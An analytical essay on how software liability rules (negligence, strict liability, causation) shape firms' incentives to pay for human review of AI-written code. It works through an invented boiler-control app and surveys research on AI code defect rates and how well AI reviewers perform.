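# Software Liability Law and the Incentive to Skip Review of AI-Generated Code

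## What software liability and code review are

Software liability is a software maker's legal duty to pay for harm its product causes to others. Code review is the examination of a program change, before release, by someone or something other than its author. Software firms decide many times a day whether to spend money on reviewing a change. Liability affects that decision because a firm has more reason to review a change if it expects to pay for any damage than if it expects others to bear it. In the United States, software makers have mostly not had to pay, while a new EU directive will treat software as a product from 9 December 2026.

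### A heating app and the people around it

The running example is an invented firm of six people that sells an app for controlling home boilers. The app reads the temperature from a wireless sensor in the hallway and switches the boiler on when the home gets too cold. AI agents write nearly all of the code, test it and often add it to the product themselves. Engineers call this agentic development.

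One autumn, an agent is asked to stop the boiler from misbehaving whenever the sensor's radio link drops out for a minute. It changes the app to keep using the last temperature it received until a new one arrives. Nobody at the firm reads the change, but it fixes the problem. In January, a sensor battery dies in an empty flat. The last reading was 19 °C, so the app keeps treating the flat as warm, the boiler stays off through four days of frost, and a pipe bursts. The same thing happens in other homes that week.

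| Party | Who they are in the example | Contract with the heating firm? | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | The company that sells access to the model behind the coding agents | Yes, as a supplier | Nothing directly |
| Software firm | The six-person maker of the app | – | Some customers, plus whatever the law makes it pay |
| Business customer | A letting company that runs the app in 300 flats | Yes | Repairs, and rent refunds to tenants who went without heat |
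| Consumer | A homeowner who bought the app on a phone | Yes, on standard terms | A ruined floor and furniture |
| Bystander | The neighbour downstairs, who has never heard of the app | No | A collapsed ceiling and a broken wrist |

Everything in the last column that falls on someone other than the software firm is external harm. Where a flat went cold but no pipe burst and nobody fell ill, the letting company's rent refund is a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage. Outside contract law, such a loss is much harder to recover than the cost of repairing a damaged ceiling.

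### Three legal routes to payment

*Products Liability*, a chapter in a University of Iowa textbook, describes three legal theories that claimants typically assert in a case about a bad product. Warranty comes from contract law, while negligence and strict product liability come from tort law, which covers wrongs between people whether or not they have a contract.

A warranty is a promise about the product. Suppose the heating firm's contract with the letting company states that the app will keep every flat above 8 °C. If a flat freezes, the letting company has to prove the promise, the breach and the loss, but how carefully the firm worked makes no difference. A sale also carries some unwritten promises, such as fitness for ordinary use, though sellers can often disclaim these. A contract can also limit how much the seller has to pay. The neighbour downstairs, who bought nothing, can rarely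 sue for breach of warranty.

Negligence is liability for taking less care than the law requires. The level of care a court requires is called the standard of care. The neighbour would have to show that the heating firm owed her a duty, that it fell below the standard, and that this caused her injury. She might argue that a careful maker of heating software would have had someone read the change, or at least tested the app with a dead sensor. Her case would be hard to prove because the firm holds the records of who read which changes.

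Justia's *Types of Products Liability Legal Claims* explains that negligence requires proof that the defendant acted carelessly, while strict liability does not. In the chapter *Product Liability*, a business textbook from Virginia Commonwealth University gives the example of a customer who falls from a faulty ladder. The customer can recover from the manufacturer without proving negligence, because some products put people at risk however carefully they are made, and injured people should have some way to get compensation. American courts widely adopted the rule after a 1963 California decision. The best-known argument for it is that manufacturers can foresee hazards that buyers cannot, insure against them, and spread the cost over everyone who buys the product. If the rule covers the app, the homeowner needs to prove only that the app was defective and that the defect caused the damage.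 US and EU law differ on whether the rule covers the app.

"Defect" has two meanings here. To an engineer, it is any error in the code, including a misspelt label on a button. In product liability law, it is a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect. The misspelt label is not a defect in this legal sense, but a program that runs exactly as its designers intended may be defective if they did not consider frost. The frozen sensor reading is a defect in both senses.

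How much code review protects a firm depends on the type of claim. A record of careful review can defeat a negligence claim even if an error caused damage. The record helps little against a strict liability claim, where review protects the firm only if it catches the error before the damage occurs.

Compensation goes to the person who suffered the loss and depends on the size of that loss, but somebody has to bring a claim. A regulator's fine goes to the state, is usually capped by statute, and can often be imposed before anybody gets hurt. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, gives an American example from chemicals law, where the environmental regulator can impose civil penalties of up to $37,500. Private claims in negligence, strict liability and warranty are separate from these penalties. The separation is not perfect, since the guide also lists restitution,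 meaning repayment to victims, among the criminal penalties. The heating firm could be fined for skipping a required test even in a mild winter when no pipe froze. In a hard winter the same fine might be far smaller than the damage, and it would not pay for the neighbour's new ceiling.

### From a change to a release

Most teams keep their code in a shared store that records every version. An author, human or AI, makes a change and opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the main code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the next steps. Reviewers inspect the changed lines and leave comments, and the author revises, until the team accepts or rejects the request. An accepted change is merged into the main code, and deployment then delivers the new version to customers. Code review grew out of code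 inspection, an older and more laborious method with formal meetings and assigned roles.

Teams supplement reading the code with automated checks, which they arrange in different ways. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026), the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses several layers of automated verification, then AI review, then human approval that depends on how risky the change is.

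**Tests** run part of the program on chosen inputs and compare the result with the expected one. They take almost no effort to repeat and are good at catching changes that break something that used to work. But a test covers only situations its author thought of. The heating app's tests include a range of temperatures and a few short radio dropouts, but none covers a sensor that goes silent for four days. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, the same wrong assumption can end up in both.

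**Automated scanning** checks code for known bad patterns, such as a password left in the program or an outside library with a published security hole. It can check a whole product in minutes. Scanners have little basis for detecting errors that depend on the program's purpose. Reusing the last known value, for example, is ordinary code that would be harmless in a music player but can be an error in other products.

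**AI review**, in the strict sense, means that an AI model examines the change and no person reads it. A good model can follow the logic of a change, and might well flag a sensor that never comes back, but it often lacks context. Developers interviewed by Newman and colleagues said that AI tools miss knowledge that a team holds but has not written down, and that this gets worse in very large or old codebases. If the heating firm's support staff know that sensor batteries tend to die in cold hallways, but nobody has written this down, the model cannot take it into account. A reviewing model that resembles the one that wrote the code may also repeat its mistake. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote.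 CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, sponsored the survey.

In **human review**, the reviewer may know the customers and the product's history, and can ask whether the change should be made. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company in the summer of 2026, and 71% of those who answered the question said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% thought it had made them worse. These figures come mostly from people who still read, or at least sort, what the tool produces, so they are weak evidence of how well AI reviews code on its own.

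Reviewers miss things because they are tired or hurried, or because the change is too long. In the same survey, 47% said that at least half the time the changes they reviewed were too large, and 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. One developer said that colleagues in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would also have damaged the way nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after merging it.

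**Merge and deployment** come last. Merging tools detect two changes that edit the same lines, but not two changes that are harmless separately and harmful together. At deployment, a cautious firm sends the new version to a few customers first, watches for crashes and complaints, and withdraws it if there are any. This catches faults that appear quickly and often, but the heating firm released its change in October, when there was no frost to reveal the problem.

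### Why AI matters here

*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) notes that code review used to keep pace with code writing because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An agent now produces a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year and the length of each human-submitted change rose 106%. If the two figures describe roughly the same changes, each developer was sending about three times as much code to review as before. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

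Much of the extra code does not turn into extra product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Successive generations of AI tools together raised the number of saved changes by 180%, but the number of releases by only 30%. The estimated elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, so when AI effort becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, producers use only about 2.5% more of it per unit of human effort. AI does not easily replace the remaining human steps, which include review, though the estimate does not separate review from the others.

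Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, isolate the effect of AI tools using work records from hundreds of firms that adopted them at different times. In the August 2026 version, they found that coding agents raised lines of code by 30% with no significant rise in finished work, and identified review as the bottleneck. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the November update, which has newer data. Lines of code rose 44% and finished tasks 13.7%, a borderline result. The time from submitting a change to its approval grew by 56.1%. Chen and Stratton estimate that the labour firms spend on coding fell by 22.7% and the labour they spend on review rose by 43.4%. Hiring does not quickly relieve the shortage of reviewers, because in 82.8% of reviews the reviewer already knew the code. Review has become a large part of what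 a change costs, and probably the part that a manager looking for savings will notice first.

Some researchers think firms should stop paying for human code review. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply, and that human review becomes a rushed formality as the queue grows. It proposes that an independent agent review each change, with a person stepping in only when the agent is unsure or the risk exceeds a set threshold. The November figures are evidence against part of this argument. Comments per change rose by 38.6%, which does not look like a formality, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff cautions that firms that pay to have their engineering measured may be more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor measure of serious failures. The proposal may still be right, because a change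 that no person has read can have passed several good checks, and nothing is lost by skipping human review if those checks catch as much as a tired engineer would.

The heating firm has to decide without knowing whether they do. Its one senior engineer needs an hour to read the sensor change, and thirty more changes are waiting. If she reads it, the firm pays for the hour and the release is delayed. If she does not, the firm saves the hour, and the cost of a burst pipe falls first on the letting company, the homeowner and the neighbour. That cost reaches the firm only if one of them has a workable legal claim and finds it worth pursuing. Who pays when an unread change does harm, and how does that affect the decision to read it?

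## How the share of harm a firm pays for sets the review it buys

For each change it ships, a software firm has two costs that depend on review. One is the review itself. The other is whatever the firm expects to pay if the change later harms somebody, which is the probability of a serious defect, times the loss such a defect causes, times the share of that loss the firm ends up paying. Writing s for that share:

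firm's cost per change = review cost + s × defect probability × loss

Society's cost is the same sum with s set to 1, because other people bear any harm the firm doesn't pay for. A firm that paid for all the harm it caused would therefore choose the level of review that is best for society by minimizing its own cost.

In practice s is usually lower, because some victims never work out that software caused the damage, some find a lawsuit too expensive, and some firms have too little money to pay. Since s combines all these cases, an s of 10% could mean that the firm pays a tenth of every loss or the whole of one loss in ten. In this section, "defect" means a code error that harms outsiders and that a court would also treat as a legal defect.

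### A worked example

Suppose a serious defect in the heating app costs outsiders $20,000, and the firm can choose no review, AI review, or AI review followed by human review. All the numbers below are invented, and real defect rates are harder to determine.

| Review | Review cost | Defect rate | Expected external harm | Society's cost | Firm's cost at s = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $200 | $200 | $20 |
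| AI review | $2 | 0.5% | $100 | $102 | $12 |
| AI plus human review | $40 | 0.2% | $40 | $80 | $44 |

The total cost to society of review and harm is lowest with the human reviewer, at $80 per change. Because the firm pays for only a tenth of the harm, its own cost is lowest without her, at $12. Dropping her saves the firm $32 per change but adds $54 in uncompensated losses for outsiders, a net loss of $22.

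Under strict liability, the firm pays the same share s of any harm, however careful it was. AI review costs $2 and prevents $100 of expected harm, so it saves the firm money once s exceeds 2%. Adding human review costs another $38 and prevents another $60 of expected harm, so it saves the firm money only once s exceeds 38/60, or about 63%.

Changing s within the range of 2% to 63% affects how much the firm pays victims but not which review it buys. A legal reform that raised s from 10% to 50% would make the heating firm pay victims five times as much, and the engineer would still not read the code change. Real firms make many kinds of code changes, though, and can send only the riskier ones to a person. If a defect in the boiler's safety cut-out would cost outsiders $200,000 and the other numbers stayed the same, human review of that code would be worth the cost to the firm once s reached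 about 6%. A moderate rise in s would then increase the number of changes that a person reviews.

### The Hand formula

Under negligence, a court has to decide how much care was enough. American lawyers usually start from a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a barge that sank in New York harbour in January 1944. The barge's attendant had been ashore for about 21 hours when it broke loose with five others, after men from a tug had carelessly adjusted the mooring lines. The barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, and it sank with its cargo of flour.

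Judge Learned Hand wrote that the barge owner's duty depended on three things: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the injury if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent if B is less than P times L. The court held only that, in a crowded wartime harbour with short January days and barges constantly moving in and out, the owner should have had somebody aboard during daylight working hours. Hand left open whether anyone had to be there at night, and thought custom might settle it.

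For software, B includes the hour a reviewer spends on the code. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on who is to blame for harm done by AI systems, counts human oversight as part of B. It also says an AI system's own risk assessments could supply the estimates of P and L that courts usually have to guess at. If the heating firm's coding agent had logged a warning that an old sensor reading might leave a boiler off, the neighbour's lawyer would want the log as evidence of the risk.

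P should include only the risk that a precaution removes, so the right comparison is between the precaution's extra cost and the reduction in expected harm. Adding a human reviewer costs $38 and removes $60 of expected harm, so a court that knew these numbers would find it negligent to leave her out.

### Strict liability, negligence and the second threshold

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the two rules in a mathematical model where lawsuits cost nothing and courts judge care correctly. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for every loss, so it minimises the same total cost as society. Under negligence, the injurer owes nothing if it took due care, which is cheaper than paying for the losses. If courts set the standard of care correctly, both rules produce the same level of care. The heating firm would buy human review under either rule if s were 1.

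The rules can lead a firm to choose different levels of review when s is lower. Suppose that the standard of care requires human review, and that a firm which does the review owes nothing for the defects it misses. Such a firm spends $40 per change. A firm that stops at AI review spends $2 and, if it is liable for all the harm, another s × $100. Skipping human review therefore costs the firm more once s exceeds 38%. The threshold has fallen from 63% because human review now also frees the firm from paying for the defects that get through. This saves the firm s × $40 per change but does not benefit the neighbour.

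The 38% figure depends on a careless firm paying for all the harm, but under ordinary negligence law a claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the carelessness. Hand's court applied the same idea to the barge. The attendant could not have stopped it from breaking loose, so its owner recovered the collision damage in full. But the attendant could have called for help before it sank, so the owner recovered only two-thirds of the damage from the sinking.

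*Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 2000), a survey of the economics of causation, repeats an example from the legal scholar Marcel Kahan. A stadium owner should build a ten-foot fence but builds a nine-foot one. The owner has to pay for damage by balls that cross between nine and ten feet, but not for damage by higher balls, which would have cleared a ten-foot fence too.

In the heating example, AI review leaves $100 of expected harm, and a human reviewer would have prevented $60 of it. Under the ordinary rule, a careless firm owes s × $60, and the threshold goes back up to 63%.

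| Rule | Firm's cost with AI review only | Firm's cost with human review as well | Human review pays once s exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $2 + s × $100 | $40 + s × $40 | 63% |
| Negligence, careless firm pays for all harm | $2 + s × $100 | $40 | 38% |
| Negligence, careless firm pays only for harm that human review would have prevented | $2 + s × $60 | $40 | 63% |

The top and bottom rows give the same threshold because the $40 of harm that even a human reviewer would miss doesn't affect the firm's choice in either case. Under strict liability the firm pays its share of that harm whatever it does, and under ordinary negligence it pays none of it.

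*An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability* (Shavell 2024) derives both negligence thresholds in general form. It uses q, the chance that a victim who ought to be paid is paid, in the same role as s here. Under the ordinary rule, a firm takes care only if q exceeds the cost of care divided by the harm that care would prevent. Shavell proposes that the claimant should have to show only that the harm would not have happened if the defendant had not engaged in the activity at all. A careless firm is then liable for all the harm, so q has to exceed only the cost of care divided by all the harm. If care costs $38 and would prevent $60 of $100 in harm, the thresholds are 63% under the ordinary rule and 38% under Shavell's.

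He proposes this because the ordinary requirement may be difficult or impossible to meet. Code review is a good example, because nobody can go back to October, show the engineer the sensor change and see whether she spots the problem. Courts deal with such doubt by asking what is more likely than not. Ben-Shahar notes that a claimant in a common law court who shows a probability above 50% usually recovers the full loss, and one who falls short gets nothing.

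In the example, the engineer catches three of every five defects that AI review leaves behind. If error rates were the only evidence, every claimant would win, including those whose defect she would have missed, and the firm would in effect pay for all the harm. If she caught only two in five, every claimant would lose and the careless firm would pay nothing. Real trials have better evidence than averages, such as whether the engineer knew about batteries dying in cold hallways. But existing negligence law could plausibly produce either threshold, depending on how much proof of causation a court demands.

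### If AI review is nearly as good

If AI review alone leaves a defect rate of 0.22% instead of 0.5%, and human review still lowers it to 0.2%, the firm is right to skip the human reviewer. She costs $38 and prevents $4 of harm, so society's total cost is $46 without her and $80 with her. Researchers who want to end human code review believe this is, or soon will be, the normal case.

Under strict liability, the firm rightly skips human review at any value of s, because even a firm that pays for all the harm prefers $46 to $80. A negligence rule that still requires human review can lead the firm to buy it anyway. If courts enforce the rule fully and a firm that skips the review pays for all the harm, AI review costs the firm $46, while human review costs $40 and removes its liability. The firm buys human review, which wastes $34 per change. Under the ordinary causation rule, the firm would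 owe only for the few defects that a human would have caught, so it compares $6 with $40 and skips human review, and the court's mistake does no damage. Shavell's proposal gets more firms to take care when care is worthwhile, but it also makes it more costly when a court requires the wrong kind of care.

A court could set the wrong standard by misreading the Hand formula. AI review leaves $44 of expected harm, and human review costs $38 more. A court that compared the $38 with the full $44 would find the firm negligent for skipping human review, even though that review would remove only $4 of the harm. Ben-Shahar discusses a 1918 case, *City of Piqua v. Morris*, in which a flood was so severe that even proper defences would have failed. Defects that a human reviewer would miss don't justify hiring one, just as the chance of such a flood doesn't justify building the defences. A standard can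 also be out of date if it comes from industry custom or a regulation that dates from when AI review was worse.

Firms would stop following an outdated standard once AI review became reliable enough. If AI review alone left fewer than 0.19% of changes defective, paying for every defective change would cost a firm less than $40 per change, averaged over all changes, so it would ignore the standard and pay the claims. Shavell pointed out in 1980 that a firm in this position is, in effect, strictly liable.

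He also observed that firms under a negligence rule ignore anything the standard of care leaves out, such as research into safety technology. If having an engineer read each change is enough to escape liability, the firm has no legal reason to invest in an AI reviewer that would catch more. Under strict liability, every extra defect caught saves the firm money, whether an engineer or an AI catches it. Strict liability leaves the method of review to the firm, so people who want to automate review have some reason to prefer it, even though it means paying more claims.

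The argument assumes the firm knows its own defect rate. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the models can share blind spots. If a firm measured its 0.22% with the same kind of model that wrote the code, the true rate might be very different. The firm will want to find that error if s is close to 1, because it pays for nearly all the resulting harm, but it has less reason to look if s is 10% and other people bear most of the loss.

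### Ten times as many changes

Total harm depends on how many changes a firm ships as well as the care it takes with each one. Strict liability and negligence affect the number of changes differently, even when courts work perfectly.

Shavell used taxis to explain the difference between negligence and strict liability. Drivers who take due care still sometimes hit a pedestrian. Under negligence they owe nothing for these accidents, so fares do not include the cost, people take too many taxis, and too many pedestrians get hurt. Under strict liability drivers pay, fares go up, and people take fewer rides. Drivers take the same care per mile under both rules, so strict liability reduces accidents only by reducing the number of miles driven.

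Suppose the heating firm ships 100 changes a year, and the engineer reads all of them. The defects she misses cause an expected $40 of harm per change, or $4,000 a year. With coding agents, the firm ships 1,000 changes a year, and she and some new colleagues read all of them just as carefully, so the expected harm rises to $40,000. A careful firm pays for none of this harm under negligence but all of it under fully enforced strict liability.

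This also affects which changes are worth making to the firm. Suppose a small new feature would earn the firm $60. Under negligence, the firm spends $40 on review, ships the feature and makes $20. But the cost to society is $80, so the firm should not have shipped it. The same is true of any change worth between $40 and $80 to the firm after the cost of writing it. Agents have made code much cheaper to write, so many more changes probably fall in that range now.

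Shavell assumed that doubling an activity doubles the expected losses, which he considered often natural but not essential to his results. This assumption fits lines of code less neatly than miles driven. Ten small changes may be no riskier than one large one, and some changes repair earlier defects, which reduces harm. But a thousand changes in a year can interact in ways that a hundred do not. The tenfold figure is a reasonable first guess, though it could be too high or too low.

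Shavell argued that courts don't treat the number of changes as part of due care because they would have to know too much. A judge can decide whether somebody should have read a change that controls a boiler, but deciding how many changes a firm of six ought to ship in a year would mean judging the value of each one to its customers. Shavell suggested that a court might partly make up for this by setting the standard of care higher than the costs and benefits of a single change would justify, since expensive care also discourages the activity. That is a respectable argument for requiring human review even where it catches little, but the requirement would discourage useful changes as well as useless ones, because the firm pays the extra $38 on both. Shavell also mentioned combining a tax on the activity with ordinary negligence.

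The longer waits for review already suggest that activity is growing faster than care. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) adds that companies often budget for AI licences before checking the changes, and compares this to a factory that buys more machines without hiring more inspectors.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a related choice, how widely a firm deploys AI that exposes it to security breaches. The firm can limit deployment for fear of its own losses, but when outsiders bear part of the loss, it may still deploy more AI than is best for society. Catalini and colleagues argue that as AI agents outpace the people who check them, shipping unverified work becomes rational for the individual firm. They recommend making firms bear the expected cost of the harm. Both results are theoretical and depend on outsiders bearing a real share of the losses.

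Strict liability also has a weakness, because it can make victims less careful. The letting company could fit a cheap frost alarm in each empty flat, but it has little reason to bother if it always gets full compensation. Courts can reduce the payment to a careless victim, as Hand's court did with the barge owner. That encourages victims to take care but doesn't limit their activity, so the company might still rely on the app in more flats than it should. Shavell proved that no liability rule can get both sides' activity right, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. He concluded that strict liability is better in practice where controlling the injurer's activity matters more than controlling the victim's. This seems to clearly favour strict liability for harm to the neighbour downstairs, whose only activity is living in her flat.

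### Costs that need no lawsuit

Firms lose money from defects even where the law requires nothing of them. Engineers drop other work to make repairs, the service may go down, and customers leave. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. Routine changes cause outages too. *When nobody checks the work* (Roda) recounts how Microsoft's cloud office services failed worldwide for about a day in November 2026, and how the US aviation regulator stopped all departing flights for over four hours the day after. In both cases, existing safeguards missed a problem caused by a routine change, and nobody has linked either case to AI.

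These losses belong in the formula as a second amount that the firm bears in full:

firm's cost per change = review cost + defect probability × (s × loss + firm's own loss)

If s is zero, nobody can sue. In the original example, AI review lowers the defect rate by half a percentage point for $2, so it pays once a serious defect costs the firm itself more than $400. One or two days of an engineer's time would cost that much. Human review lowers the rate by a further 0.3 points for $38, so it pays only if the firm's own loss exceeds about $12,700. A few homeowners deleting the app would not cost the firm that much, but losing the letting company, with its 300 flats, might. A firm with a handful of large customers may therefore buy human review as well, even when it can't be sued, while a firm with thousands of small ones buys only AI review.

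But customers can punish a careless firm only if they can tell which firms are careless. In Akerlof's (1970) *The Market for "Lemons"*, sellers of used cars know whether a car is good or a "lemon" but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars keep them, so average quality falls, buyers offer less, and more of the better cars leave the market.

In Akerlof's model, this process can end all trade. Quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, each owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at 1.5 times that, so every car should be sold. But at any price p up to 2, only owners of cars worth p or less will sell, so the average car on offer has quality p/2. Buyers value that at three-quarters of p, which is less than the price, so nobody buys. Above 2, every car is for sale, but the average quality is only 1, so buyers will pay no more than 1.5.

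Software markets rarely collapse like this, since many people buy software without knowing how well anyone reviewed it. Shavell's restaurant example fits software better. Diners know roughly how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning, but cannot see how clean a particular kitchen is. A restaurant that spends more on hygiene therefore cannot charge more for its meals, so without liability none spends enough. Similarly, a homeowner choosing between two heating apps sees the price, the screenshots and some reviews by users whose sensors have not yet failed. If one maker pays $38 more per change to have a person read the code, the homeowner cannot tell, and the other maker can charge less.

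Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences among the institutions that help. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, so it raises s by contract. Customers could ask the heating firm for one, though software sellers more often use the contract to limit what they owe. A brand lets customers retaliate by buying less in future. That works well for a crash that everybody sees on release day, but less well for a change that ships in October and bursts a pipe in January, when the homeowner may blame the sensor, the boiler or the plumber.

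Better information would do little for the neighbour, because she never bought the app and has no purchases to withhold. Even a letting company that knew exactly how each maker reviewed its code would choose between them based on its own repairs and rent refunds. It would have no commercial reason to consider the damage to her ceiling or the injury to her wrist unless it expected to pay for them.

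## How often AI-written code is defective and what review catches

The heating firm compared AI review with review by its engineer using invented defect rates. Researchers have measured real rates, but they count different things, and few of their counts can be used directly in a formula about harm to outsiders. In this section, a defect is any error in the code, whether or not a court would treat it as a legal defect.

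### Defects in AI-written code

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 whose figures look far apart. Wessling found that 45% of code samples from AI models failed security tests, and that newer and larger models did no better. Wessling works for Veracode, which sells code scanning and so has an interest in a high figure. Schreiber and Tippe scanned 7,703 files on GitHub that credited an AI tool and found at least one known type of security weakness in 12.1% of them, with the highest rates in Python. Newer models have since replaced the ones both studies covered.

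Neither figure measures the chance that a change will harm somebody. Customers never use samples written for a test, and many files on GitHub never run anywhere important. Scanner counts also miss most logic bugs, such as the heating app's frozen sensor reading. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines these as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

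*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares AI-written and human-written versions of the same programs in Python, Java and C, a comparison it notes is usually missing from security studies. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) matched likely AI-written code in real projects with human-written code. The two were similar in structure, though the AI code had more comments and other files reused it less. Security differences depended on the language, so a single multiplier can't convert a human defect rate into an AI one. The study may understate the differences because it had to infer which code came from AI, and wrong guesses make the two groups look more alike. It also covers only code that developers chose to keep.

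Human-written code is a low standard for AI-written code to meet. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had used its models to find and disclose 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, or about seven per project. People presumably wrote most of that code, and anyone could have reviewed it.

AI models do much worse on difficult repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. Many patches closed only some of the routes, or passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. The researchers work for 1Password, which sells security software, and newer models have since replaced the two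 they tested. Six hard cases can't establish a defect rate for routine changes, but they show that passing tests can be weak evidence that a change is sound.

### What human reviewers catch

The best-known figure for human review comes from Michael Fagan, who reported in 1976 that formal inspections found most errors before testing began, in some cases up to 80%. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) recounts that those inspections had trained moderators, written checklists and face-to-face meetings, and that no code moved on until someone had verified the corrections. Those conditions were much more favorable than those of the heating firm's engineer, who has only an hour, with thirty more changes waiting.

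Skipping the inspection meeting probably lets few extra defects through. Votta found that inspectors spotted most defects while preparing alone, and Johnson and Tjahjono found no significant difference in detection between inspections with and without meetings. Most of the benefit seems to come from one person reading carefully, and reviewers have less time for that as the queue of code awaiting review grows.

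Reviewers very likely catch a smaller share of defects as changes get larger and more numerous. Kamalı and colleagues list reviewers' workload and the complexity of a change among the factors that affect review quality, and many developers in the Newman survey admitted to reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted. This evidence doesn't show how many more defects reviewers miss in a 1,000-line change than in a 100-line one.

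Review time per line is a rough substitute. In the November update from Chen and Stratton, lines of code and review labour rose by almost the same percentage, so the average firm in their sample spent about as much review labour on each line as before. At Meta, where each developer was sending about three times as much code to review, reviewers would have needed about three times as many hours to spend the same time on each line.

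The evidence on whether reviewers look less closely at AI-written code is mixed. *Securing AI-Generated Code* summarises work by Ji and colleagues, who found that developers trust AI output too much, skip critical review, and rate AI-written code as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary. But Kamalı and colleagues cite a finding that AI-written contributions go through more rounds of review than human ones. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers are being careful or that the code is worse when submitted. An experiment that gave reviewers the same change under a human's name and an AI's name would help distinguish these explanations.

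### What AI reviewers catch

*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tests AI reviewers on 174 cases, each containing one known defect. A reviewer scores a hit if at least one of its comments identifies that defect. The benchmark also counts comments that are useful in other ways, such as pointing out an unusual input that the code doesn't handle. AI models judge the comments, so the benchmark scores the same comments with different judges to check how much the results vary. Since every case contains a defect, the detection score does not measure how often a reviewer would reject a sound change.

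Rejecting sound changes seems to be the more common mistake. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) gave five models short programs and asked whether each met its specification. Claude 4.5 often accepted no more than 6–7% of the buggy programs, but it rejected correct ones at a moderate to high rate. More elaborate instructions increased false rejections across the models. Newer models have replaced these too, but in November *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found the same pattern among AI reviewers of hardware designs. Asking the model for its reasoning before its verdict produced the biggest improvement in that study. The study also found that artificial bugs hid some of the reviewers' misses, which suggests that benchmarks built on planted bugs overstate detection.

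False alarms matter because most changes are sound. Suppose 1% of changes have a serious defect, and an AI reviewer rejects 95% of the defective changes and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 changes, it rejects 9 or 10 defective ones and 198 sound ones, so fewer than one rejection in twenty is correct. If the heating firm's engineer spends an hour checking each rejection, at $38 an hour, the checks raise the cost of AI review from $2 to about $10 per change.

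The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, used to pay for reports of security flaws. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), they ended the payments after AI-generated reports pushed the share of reports they could confirm below 5%.

AI can also filter out false alarms from code scanners. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) used models to sort scanner warnings at a company. The best method classified 93–94% of them correctly, and all the models took much less time than manual review, at an acceptable cost. But sorting warnings cannot reveal a bug that the scanner missed, and the study dealt mainly with memory errors, which follow clearer patterns than most bugs.

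The benefit of adding AI to human review is less certain for serious defects. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers with AI help reported a larger number of minor problems but not of severe ones. They suggest that the tool may draw attention towards the easier problems. The heating firm's reviewers could flag many untidy variable names and still miss the defect that makes the boiler ignore dead sensors.

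### Whether reviewers miss the same defects

Two reviewers are worth much more than one only if they miss different things. Suppose that each misses 40% of defects. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If they miss exactly the same defects, the second reviewer adds nothing and 40% escape. With a correlation of ρ between their misses, the share that escapes both is:

share missed by both = 0.16 + 0.24ρ

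At a correlation of 0.5, 28% escape, so the second reviewer catches only 30% of what the first one left.

AI models do share errors. In *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 agents, including some assigned to argue against the claim, unanimously endorsed a security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. The agents shared a false alarm rather than a missed defect, but the case shows that agreement among many agents can be weak evidence. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) cites earlier work finding that models used as judges recognise and favour their own output, which is a concern when one model both writes and reviews a change. *RTLReviewBench* recommends combining different models, or running a simulation when they disagree, rather than asking the same model again. None of these results gives a value for ρ.

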